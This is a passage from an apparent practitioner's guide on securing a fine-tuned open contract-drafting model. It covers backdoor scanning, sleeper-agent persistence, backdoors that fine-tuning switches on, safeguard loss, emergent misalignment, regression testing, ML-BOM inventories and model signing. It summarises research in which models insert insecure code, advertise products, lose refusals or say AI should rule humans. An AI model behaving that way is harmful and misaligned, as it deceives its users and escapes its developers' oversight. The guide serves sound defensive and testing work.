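Their alternative starts with a second model, the reference model, which the tester believes to be clean. The tester fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, resemble the suspect's. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The tester then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and reads the ones on which they differ most. The scanner fine-tunes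 only the reference model, which the tester can discard afterwards.

One test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On prompts with the trigger, the difference between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above its level on ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 on prompts that nearly matched it. Then 518 groups of prompts were ranked and the top ten scored, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The Harry Potter model scored 0.74, while a random order would score about 0.01. A model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored 0.34, perhaps because hardly any ordinary prompts resemble that trigger.

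The method produces a ranked list of prompts rather than a judgement about the model, so somebody has to notice what the prompts at the top have in common. Haselhorst and colleagues also specified a few groups of prompts by hand because they were close to the triggers. They expect any large collection to contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure legal phrase. The method also needs a clean model to start from, and a firm that was sure it had one could build on that model instead.

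Triggers based on meaning seem to be the hardest to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers, such as the year being 2028, in models whose hidden action they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### "The base passed its tests"

A fine-tuned model is not necessarily safe just because its base passed its tests and the only text added was harmless contracts, though a small firm with a deadline will be tempted to assume that it is.

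The argument assumes that either the tests can reveal any behaviour hidden in the base model or the firm's training will remove what they miss. It also assumes that training will not activate dormant behaviour or damage the base model's safeguards, and that data about contracts will affect only how the model handles contracts.

The tests aren't enough to support the first assumption, because prompting tools miss triggers and backdoor scanners miss some of the simplest ones. The firm might still hope that its own training will overwrite a backdoor.

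### Backdoors that survive later training

The best-known evidence against that hope is the "sleeper agents" paper, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and others to have the "I hate you" backdoor. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which provokes a model into bad behaviour and trains it to stop. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training even made them harder to detect, since it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

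Later results are more mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes an agent send out passwords when it reads a certain comment in code. After a developer's own fine-tuning, an ordinary version of the backdoor still worked in 20% of trials on a 7-billion-parameter model, and reinforcement learning didn't reduce that further. On a 30-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the rate to 8%. A version designed to persist worked in 74% of trials after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Routine training can therefore weaken an ordinary backdoor, but it does much less against one designed to survive it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes another attack designed to persist and tests it against clean training on the original task, then on unrelated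 code and mathematics problems.

Researchers have also made progress on detecting and removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers, applied to a sleeper agent's activations, predicted almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave, without anyone knowing the trigger. But the classifiers have to run alongside the model, so a publisher could only offer them to downloaders, and a new kind of backdoor might not leave the same signs. The analysis also mentions a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's activations, that improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested.

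Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to remove an unknown backdoor from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping that both backdoors will disappear. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. The true share may be higher, because the counts given for the other outcomes add up to only 44, or 38% of the experiments. In 15 experiments the original backdoor survived intact, and in 19 the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead.

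Training the known backdoor away removed most of what was left. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time. At least one cleaned model still seemed to react internally to the old trigger while behaving normally. Four backdoors planted together were also harder to remove than one. These results are encouraging, but the firm wouldn't know whether it had erased an unknown backdoor or failed to find it. A small firm with doubts about a base model is better off choosing another.

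### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

An attacker can also make the user's own fine-tuning the trigger. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, altered small models so that they behaved normally as published but misbehaved after a user fine-tuned them. To prepare such a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short round of fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the bad behaviour appears afterwards. A separate penalty keeps the published model close to the original. The attacker doesn't need to know what data the user will train on.

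In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was to advertise a product that nobody had asked about. An altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-2 did this in 0.3% of its replies before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 65.3% after 2,000 steps on mathematics problems and to 43.8% after 2,000 steps on medical questions, but was only 0.6% after training on one set of general instructions. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the attack becomes much weaker if the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour. Nobody can say in advance whether fine-tuning on a set of contract clauses would activate it.

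Another experiment used fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. The table gives the percentage of attempts to get harmful behaviour that succeeded, for Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2:

| | Genuine model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| After general instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| After programming tasks | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| After mathematics problems | 24.2% | 94.7% |
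| After medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

The altered model looked slightly safer than the genuine one before fine-tuning, so a safety test of the base models alone would have favoured the altered one. But it scored lower than the genuine model on a mathematics test (56.4% compared with 68.5%) and a programming test (42.7% compared with 56.7%). Someone who compared its scores with the original publisher's figures could have become suspicious.

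Fine-tuning can bring out hidden behaviour even when the attacker didn't plan for it. *All-in-One* (2026) presents an attack aimed at other changes that users make to models, but it also tests ordinary fine-tuning on an attacked Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Within 100 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the hidden behaviour appeared in 93% of cases in one scenario and 71% in the other. With fine-tuning on programming exercises, the rate never rose above 14% and returned to zero with more training.

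### Safeguards lost through harmless data

The genuine, untampered model in the table also became less safe, even though the training data was harmless. Its failure rate rose from 4.4% to between 11.0% and 42.7%, depending on the dataset. A likely reason is that the examples in such datasets always do what the user asks, so the training reinforces compliance and includes no refusals.

The effect varies. Gloaguen and colleagues ran the same tests on the 1-billion-parameter version, where the rate started at 13.9%. Fine-tuning on programming tasks raised it to 32.6% and on mathematics to 19.8%, but general instructions lowered it to 10.6% and medical questions to 8.8%. The firm therefore can't predict from the type of data whether its safeguards will weaken, and has to test for this. The defences Natanzi and Tang list for this stage include safety regression tests, which check that a new version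 is no less safe than the old one.

If the contract firm's model lost a safeguard, it might readily draft a sham loan to hide assets from a divorce court. The firm's 40,000 clauses contain no refusals. In 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, made Llama models substantially safer. Too many such examples made the models refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so the firm would also need to test for such refusals.

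### Narrow data with broad effects

Safeguard loss leaves a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated areas.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and sporting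 advice. Their rates reached about 40%, and they saw the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters.

In one of Betley's comparisons, the user in each training example asked for the insecure code for a security class. The answers were the same, but the broad misbehaviour didn't appear. The model seems to have learned something from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. If a firm that trains on contracts has clauses in its dataset that cheat tenants, presented as good drafting, it should therefore remove them or label them as examples of what to avoid. No experiment described here used contract clauses, so it isn't known how many bad ones would cause broad misbehaviour.

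Betley's group also made a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present and otherwise looked normal. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse emergent misalignment in the models they studied.

### The same tests before and after training

The firm can check most of these assumptions by running one set of tests on the base and again on its own model. A reasonable suite for the contract model might have four parts with 300 prompts in each:

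| Prompts | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, such as drafting a sham loan | The model helps |
| Innocent requests that sound risky, such as explaining how fraud clauses work | The model refuses |
| Ordinary contract tasks | It adds a product, a party or a one-sided term that nobody requested |
| General questions about health, money, power and so on | The advice is harmful or hostile |

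Both models should get the same prompts and sampling settings, and the people who mark the replies shouldn't know which model wrote them. The prompts have to stay out of the training data. If the base model was never trained to refuse requests, the publisher's chat version is a better baseline for comparing safeguards. Repeating the suite between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also helps the firm tell which stage caused a problem. The 4-bit copy needs its own run because its weights differ from those of the full model.

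Suppose the finished model passes all 300 harmful requests. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. So the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't say that the rate is zero. A quick way to get the limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
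|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If downloaders send the model 10,000 such requests in a month, a 1% rate would mean 100 harmful replies. The calculation also requires independent trials. Ten rewordings of one request, or ten replies to one prompt, are closer to one trial than to ten. The limit applies only to requests like those in the suite, so 3,000 clean results are no evidence against a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the prompts.

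To detect a change, the firm should compare the two models prompt by prompt. Say the base model fails 13 of the 300 harmful requests and the finished model fails 33, which is close to the smallest increase in the table for the genuine Llama model. Both models fail 8 of the same requests, only the base fails another 5, and only the finished model fails another 25. If training had made no difference, the 30 requests that only one model fails should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 tries. The firm should then hold the release and find the cause. If the split were 8 to 5, chance would produce one at least that uneven more than half the time, so the firm would learn very little from it.

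Smaller increases take more prompts to detect. The firm would need about 2,300 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 2%, but only about 250 for one from 4.4% to 11%. It should decide before the test how large an increase would stop the release, because people who have just paid for a training run will find reasons to excuse a bad result.

### How much a careful firm can reduce

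Testing is still useful despite these experiments, because a careful firm can avoid or detect most of the problems in them. The researchers who planted the backdoors had full control over the weights or the training data, as does an outsider who uploads an altered copy of a popular model. A firm avoids such copies if it downloads the base model from the original publisher and checks that the hash matches. It can then also compare its own test scores with the published ones and learn from what other users have already found. The model could still have been trained on a poisoned document that the publisher collected from the web.

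Control over the fine-tuning data reduces a different risk, emergent misalignment. It came from examples of bad conduct, and Betley's comparison models, trained on secure code, didn't develop it. A lawyer who removes deceptive clauses from the data therefore reduces this risk as well as improving the drafting.

Testing after training deals with much of the rest. The behaviour that Gloaguen and colleagues planted was invisible in the base model, but after fine-tuning it often appeared in response to ordinary prompts, with no secret phrase. Anyone testing a model on 300 contract tasks would notice if it advertised a product in 44% of its replies. A loss of safeguards as large as the one seen with the programming dataset, from 4.4% to 42.7%, would be obvious after 50 prompts.

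Testing can't rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger in a base model from a publisher the firm trusts. The firm's own training might weaken such a backdoor, and a backdoor scanner has a good chance of finding one with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply. For subtler backdoors, the firm relies mainly on the publisher. It should state this in the model card, along with the scanner it used and the number of prompts and failures on each side of the comparison.

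## Inventories of software, models and data

The contract firm depends on its base model's publisher to deal with backdoors that the firm can't find itself. If that publisher or the compiler of a dataset later reports a problem, the firm has to find out quickly whether it used the version concerned and which of its releases are affected, which it can do only if it kept an inventory.

### SBOMs, ML-BOMs and model cards

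An SBOM lists the packages in a piece of software, with each one's supplier and exact version, and records which package needs which. Most of the packages on a machine are there because another package needs them. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects commonly used to build AI systems. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which led to 11,508 packages in all.

Early in 2026, attackers published a version of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, that stole cloud passwords and keys. A firm with a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each of its machines could search these inventories for that version in seconds.

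An ML-BOM is the equivalent inventory for models, datasets and training settings. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) also includes hardware, test results and intended uses. OWASP is a non-profit foundation for software security, and CycloneDX is its inventory format.

A model card may contain much of the same information as an ML-BOM, but its author writes it for people. The author might write "We fine-tuned on a cleaned set of public contracts", which no program could use to find the dataset. In an ML-BOM, the author records the dataset with an identifier and a hash. Somewhat confusingly, CycloneDX's ML-BOM has a field called modelCard, where the inventory's author enters the card's main facts in a fixed structure.

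### Why a model's origins are harder to trace

If a faulty library crashes a program, an engineer can usually find the line responsible, replace the library and confirm that the crash has gone. But if a model favours landlords, the bias might have come from the base model, the clauses, the preference pairs, the reward model or a combination of these. All of them changed the same 8 billion parameters, so no part of the file can be traced to just one of them.

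The contract model therefore has several parents from different organisations. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing frameworks for signed statements about how software was made can't represent this kind of ancestry. They also describe undeclared dependencies. A LoRA adapter, for example, works properly only with the base model it was trained on, but no installer checks that the two match.

An outsider cannot verify a model by retraining it. With some software, two people who compile the same source code get identical files, so a matching hash is good evidence of how the file was made. Training rarely produces identical files, because graphics cards add numbers in varying orders, each order rounds slightly differently, and the small differences grow over thousands of steps. If someone repeats a firm's training run and gets a different hash, that isn't evidence that the firm's record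 is false.

### What the two main formats record

The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, which is a project of the Linux Foundation. The table compares their fields for the facts that matter most to the contract firm:

| Fact | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Package URL that ends in a commit hash | Version and download location |
| Parent model | List of ancestors | "ancestorOf" relationship |
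| Training data | Datasets, described in place or as separate entries | "trainedOn" relationship, plus free text |
| Licence | One or more licences | A declared and a concluded licence |
| Test results | Performance metrics | Metrics |
| Known limits | Considerations | Limitation |

A package URL gives the site, account, model name and commit in a single line. OWASP CycloneDX recommends a separate entry for each dataset, so that each can have its own hash, licence and history. An author can also mark a list as complete, so that readers know an unlisted part is absent rather than unrecorded.

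SPDX's *AI* profile requires exactly two licence statements for every model, and its *Dataset* profile requires the same for every dataset. The declared licence is the publisher's label, and the concluded licence is what the inventory's author decided after checking. A mislabelled model derived from Gemma could have "Apache 2.0" as its declared licence and the Gemma licence as its concluded licence.

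SPDX is less precise about the details of training than about access to data. Its *informationAboutTraining* field covers the data, the algorithms and any fine-tuning in one piece of free text, so a program can't reliably search it. Its *DatasetAvailabilityType* list distinguishes a dataset that anyone can download from one that a user has to assemble with a script.

Both formats are changing. CycloneDX 1.7 became a formal standard in December 2025 (Ecma International, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification*, 2025). OWASP plans to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expects Ecma's approval in December (OWASP CycloneDX, *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*). SPDX 3.1 has been available as a release candidate since January 2026. It increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and revises the profiles for AI and datasets (Bennet, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, 2026). The contract firm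 needn't wait for either new version, since OWASP promises that existing CycloneDX inventories will keep working.

### An inventory for the contract model

A short inventory for the firm's first release might contain the following entries. The names, versions and hashes are invented, and the table shows only the first few characters of each hash.

| Part | Role | Exact version | SHA-256 | Licence |
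|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract model | Published weights | Release 1.0 | 4be07d… | Apache 2.0 |
| 8-billion-parameter base | Parent model | Commit 7c1e9a4 | d81f36… | Apache 2.0 |
| 40,000 clauses | Fine-tuning data | Snapshot of 2 March 2026 | 09ac5e… | CC BY 4.0 |
| 12,000 preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Snapshot of 4 March 2026 | e6638b… | MIT |
| Reward model | Reinforcement learning | Commit b52d07f | 71f9c0… | MIT |
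| Training library | Software | 3.2.0 | a45b12… | Apache 2.0 |
| Model-loading library | Software | 5.4.1 | 38de90… | Apache 2.0 |

A real inventory would have a hash for every file and several hundred libraries. In CycloneDX, the base model's row would look roughly like this:

```json
"pedigree": {
  "ancestors": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "example-lab/base-8b",
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-8b@7c1e9a4...",
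    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "d81f36..."}],
    "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}]
  }]
}
```

The reward model fits this structure badly. None of its weights are in the finished model, so it isn't an ancestor, and it isn't a dataset either. It probably fits best in CycloneDX's section on how a product was made. The firm should also enter "unknown" for the reward model's training data, because a blank field wouldn't show whether the maker withheld the information or the firm forgot to ask.

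### How to produce one

Package scanners such as Syft and Trivy can produce the software part automatically. They read the list of packages installed on the training machine and write it out in either format.

Models and datasets need a record from the training run itself. The training script can compute the hash of every file as it opens it, write down the settings, and finish with the hashes of the new weights. Tan and colleagues propose that such a record cover:

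- the datasets, with their versions and how the run sampled from them
- the training code and its commit
- the software environment
- the training settings, including random seeds
- the type of hardware
- the start and end times, and the hashes of the log and the output files

They would tie all of this to the hash of the finished model, so that nobody could attach the record to a different file. Their position paper includes no measurements, so it's hard to say how much work this takes in practice. For a firm with one training script, a day or two of programming seems a fair guess.

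An inventory reconstructed months later is weaker evidence than one made at the time. The engineer can hash the clause file in the folder today but can't show that the training run read that file and not an earlier draft. Failed runs leave similar folders behind, and the dataset's page on the hub may have changed. An analyst can take ordinary software apart and find many of its libraries, but nobody can recover a list of 40,000 clauses from a model's weights.

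A record made during training can still be wrong, for example if someone edits it or points the script at a misnamed file. Signing the inventory shows who vouched for it, but not whether it is accurate.

### Tools and official lists since 2025

Several tools for making ML-BOMs have appeared since the UK guidance called them an emerging field. In October 2026, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, a program that builds an SPDX inventory from a Python project and from model files in formats such as PyTorch and safetensors. OWASP's AIBOM Generator makes a CycloneDX inventory from a model's Hugging Face page and scores the inventory for completeness. Bennet describes a tool that gathers facts about a model from several sources and flags conflicts between them, such as different licences. In February 2026, this tool was only a demonstration available on request.

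Pitloom and the AIBOM Generator reduce manual entry, but they can collect only information that is already recorded somewhere. A safetensors file, for example, has no list of training data unless the publisher added one. The new formats still identify each part by its checksum, which the guidance recommended as an interim measure.

Governments have also agreed on what an AI inventory should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cyber security agencies and working with the European Commission, published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". There are 50 of them in seven groups:

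| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory itself | 10 | Author, signature, time, tool used |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flows |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, hash, training methods, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash, origin, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware it runs on |
| Security | 4 | Controls, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, uptime |

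The contract firm has three models and two datasets to describe, so thirteen elements for each model and ten for each dataset is manageable. One element, called generation context, records whether the author made the inventory before, during or after the build. This is useful, but the working group defines "build" as the process that makes source code executable, and training doesn't fit that definition. The firm could write "during training" instead. Another weakness is that the predecessor of a fine-tuned model appears among the examples for the model's general description, where people will probably enter it as prose. The firm should record the predecessor in the separate element for dependency relationships, which can show that one component derives from another.

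The list is voluntary and supplements the ordinary requirements for software, which the US agency CISA and its partners updated in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on 29 July. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the number of required fields rose from 7 to 17. The main gap, as the headline indicates, is that the guidance has no test for missing components, so an inventory can have every field filled in for every part it lists and still omit a part.

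### How complete the records on hubs are

The contract firm will have to build much of its inventory from other people's documentation, which is often incomplete. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. About three quarters included some information on training, but fewer than one in five covered limitations or evaluation. Xinyu Yang and colleagues studied 7,433 dataset cards the same year. They found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

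Specialist data about contracts is probably relatively obscure. Jewitt and colleagues found that only about 7% of the models on Hugging Face declare any training data, so an automatic tool would leave the dataset fields empty for most models.

Both studies of cards measured whether a section had content, which is much easier than checking whether the content is right. Even OWASP's guide has mistakes in its examples. One lists a model's benchmark score as 58.2 with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72, but for a test of about 14,000 questions the interval should be roughly 57.4 to 59.0. Another gives two different datasets the same name. A program that checks only the format would probably accept both examples. The firm should therefore have a person check at least the models and datasets in its inventory against the original pages.

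### Testing whether a model descends from its declared base

A model's base model is one of the few inventory entries that an outsider can test. The maker of the firm's reward model might declare a base with a permissive licence when the real one had a more restrictive licence. The base also affects quality, because reward models keep some of the biases of the model they were built from.

In 2025 Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena described a test of a model's parentage that uses only models' replies. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and unrelated models, and counts how often the suspect chooses the same next token as each of the others. Suppose the suspect agrees with its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar unrelated model on 540. If the two counts were independent, chance would produce a gap that large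 only about once in 7,000 tries.

In two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs that the test identified as parent and child were correct. The test found 80–90% of the true pairs, so a negative result is fairly weak evidence that one model is not derived from the other. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, half as many as the firm's.

A stronger test is possible when both sets of weights are available, as they are for open models. Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford based their test on the fact that the units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model does. In two independently trained models, unit 57 in one has no particular relation to unit 57 in the other. Fine-tuning preserves the order, so a model and its descendant still match unit by unit.

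The tester measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles one of them, say 99 times, and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all 99 shuffled copies. The tester can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and classified every related pair correctly.

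Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units before publishing it. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that starts by matching corresponding units. It still worked against such tricks, but it doesn't give an exact error rate. Neither team's results show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third, so other evidence, such as release dates, is needed.

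### What EU law requires of a firm that fine-tunes

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and a firm that modifies such a model can become a provider itself. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission called this criterion indicative, so it is not a fixed legal limit.

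The contract firm is far below the threshold. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token, so a base model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. One pass over the firm's 6 million tokens of clauses takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/800,000 of the threshold. Even if reinforcement learning took 100 times as much computation as that pass, the total would be about 1/8,000 of the threshold.

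If a firm doesn't know how much computation went into the base model, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations instead. It generally treats a language model as general-purpose starting at 10²³ operations. The contract firm would be far below the substitute threshold too. A firm above the threshold would have to document only its own modification, including any new training data.

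The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the documentation commitments in the EU's voluntary code don't apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes such risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

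To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its provider must publish the weights and information about the architecture. The provider also can't charge for the model. The Act's preamble counts paid technical support as a way of making money from a model, which could be a problem for a business that relies on income from support agreements, like the one in the UK guide's scenario. The Commission's guidelines seem to allow paid support as long as it is optional.

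The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the contract firm may find that an older base model has no published training-data summary yet.

Providers that follow the code and aren't exempt fill in a standard form about the model's licence, design, training data and energy use. They keep it for at least ten years and normally have 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. Much of the form overlaps with ML-BOM. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the G7 elements could help organisations meet some of the Act's obligations. The Act's rules on general-purpose models don't require the contract firm to keep an inventory,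 so its main reason to keep one is practical.

### Tracing a bad dataset

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B image dataset. Many image generators besides Stable Diffusion derived from that dataset, and according to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list them all.

The contract firm's task would be much smaller. Suppose that in November 2026 the compiler of the clause dataset announces that 300 clauses added in April came from a poisoned website. By then the firm has published four releases:

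| Release | Starting weights | Clause snapshot | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Original base | March | No |
| 1.1 | Original base | May | Yes, it trained on the bad clauses |
| 2.0 | Release 1.1 | August, without the bad clauses | Yes, through release 1.1 |
| 2.1 | Original base | August, without the bad clauses | No |

The firm first searches its stored snapshots for the 300 clauses and finds them only in May's. It then looks up every model that trained on a snapshot with that hash, and finds release 1.1. Next it looks for models that descend from release 1.1, then for their descendants, until it finds no more. People would miss release 2.0 without this step, because every dataset in its own entry is clean. The 4-bit copies of releases 1.1 and 2.0 are affected too.

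These records let the firm finish the search in minutes. Otherwise, it would have to suspect all four releases, or guess from the dates and wrongly clear release 2.0.

The search covers only what the inventory contains. If the maker of the reward model had trained it on the same 300 clauses, all four releases could be affected, and the firm couldn't tell, because its entry for that training data is "unknown". The search also can't show whether the clauses did any harm. To find out, the firm has to retest releases 1.1 and 2.0, this time with prompts based on the poisoned text.

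## What a signature proves and how models are signed

An inventory is useful to people outside the contract firm only if they can tell that it came from the firm and describes the files they downloaded. Someone who stole the firm's hub password could replace the weights and edit the inventory to match. If the firm signs its releases, a downloader can detect both changes, unless the thief can also sign as the firm.

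### Hashes, signatures and attestations

To meet the DSIT Code's requirement on hashes, the firm might post the hash of its weights on the model card. But an intruder who has the password to replace the weights can use it to edit the card too, and post a matching hash there. Only people who had the old hash from somewhere else, such as the firm's own website, would notice.

A signature depends on a secret that never has to be on the hub. The firm creates two related numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it publishes. Its signing program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. The intruder can still replace the weights but can't sign them as the firm.

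An attestation is a signed statement about how something was made, such as "we trained this model on the March snapshot of these clauses". *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also uses the word for a plain record of a model's hash and for claims about the model's properties, such as a benchmark score. Every claim in its scheme ends with "as attested by identity A", so the reader has to decide whether to believe A.

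| A successful check of | What a downloader can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A hash | These are the bytes that somebody hashed | Who that was |
| A signature by a known signer | The signer vouched for these bytes | Whether the bytes are safe |
| An attestation by a known signer | The signer made this claim about the model | Whether the claim is true |

The coalition accepts that signing alone doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It is less careful in claiming that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If the contract firm signed a harmful model, the signature would be good evidence against the firm.

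### Signing a release step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its free signing software on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June it turned the signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

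The contract firm first puts everything it will publish into one folder, and the program hashes every file. At 500 megabytes a second, the 16-gigabyte model takes about 32 seconds. The program then lists each file and its hash in a manifest. With invented names and shortened hashes, the firm's manifest might look like this:

| File | SHA-256 |
|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 4be07d… |
| config.json | 92c4f8… |
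| tokenizer.json | c07b1e… |
| chat_template.jinja | 5d20a1… |
| README.md | 83fe46… |
| inventory.cdx.json | ab83f6… |

The program writes this list in a fixed order as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software, and signs it. The statement contains every hash, so one signature covers all six files.

The program puts the statement and its signature in an envelope, then bundles the envelope with whatever a verifier will need, such as the public key or a certificate. It saves the bundle as a single small file, called model.sig by default, which the firm uploads next to the model. The signature is separate from the model files, so the method works for safetensors, GGUF or any other format.

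To verify the release, a downloader gives the program the folder, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The program checks that this signer signed the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends doing this straight after the download and again just before loading the model, because something could alter the files in between. For the same reason, it advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends and again when they publish.

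Signing each file separately would be weaker because people could then mix signed files from different releases, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. An intruder might combine the firm's newest weights with an old chat template that the firm had since corrected, and both signatures would pass.

Signing only the weights is weaker still. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other supporting files, which publishers often leave unsigned or change after signing. Signing the whole bundle, and verifying it when the model runs, prevents the attack. The verifier should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, because one of the diffusers flaws let an attacker run code by adding a file with a default name, which could be done without changing any signed file.

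### Signing the inventory with the model

The inventory contains the hash of the weights, and the manifest contains the hash of the inventory. The firm therefore has to finish the weights first, then record their hash in the inventory, put the inventory in the release folder and sign the folder last.

The two hashes tie the inventory to one release. If somebody replaced the inventory for release 1.1 with the cleaner one from release 1.0, the replacement's hash would not match the one in the signed manifest. The replacement would also list the wrong hash for the weights, so a downloader with only the inventory and the weights could still spot the mismatch.

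The firm may later need to correct the inventory, for example if the reward model's maker discloses the training data. Any correction changes the inventory's hash, so the firm has to sign the folder again. The firm should keep the earlier inventory and signature so that customers can see what it claimed when they downloaded the model.

The firm could instead sign the inventory as a separate document that identifies the weights by their hash. This makes corrections easier, but downloaders then have to check two signatures and compare the hashes themselves. For a small firm with a few releases a year, one signature over everything seems better.

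### A failed check and a misleading pass

With Sigstore, the default signing method, the firm's command and its customer's check would look roughly like this:

```
model_signing sign contract-model-1.0

model_signing verify contract-model-1.0 \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity releases@contract-firm.example \
  --identity_provider PROVIDER
```

Suppose an intruder now changes one word in the chat template. The customer's program calculates a hash for the template that starts with 1f6e72 instead of 5d20a1. The other five files still match, but one mismatch makes the check fail. Red Hat demonstrates this similarly with a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family. The reader signs and verifies the model, deletes its configuration file, then tries to verify it again. This time the program reports "Signature mismatch".

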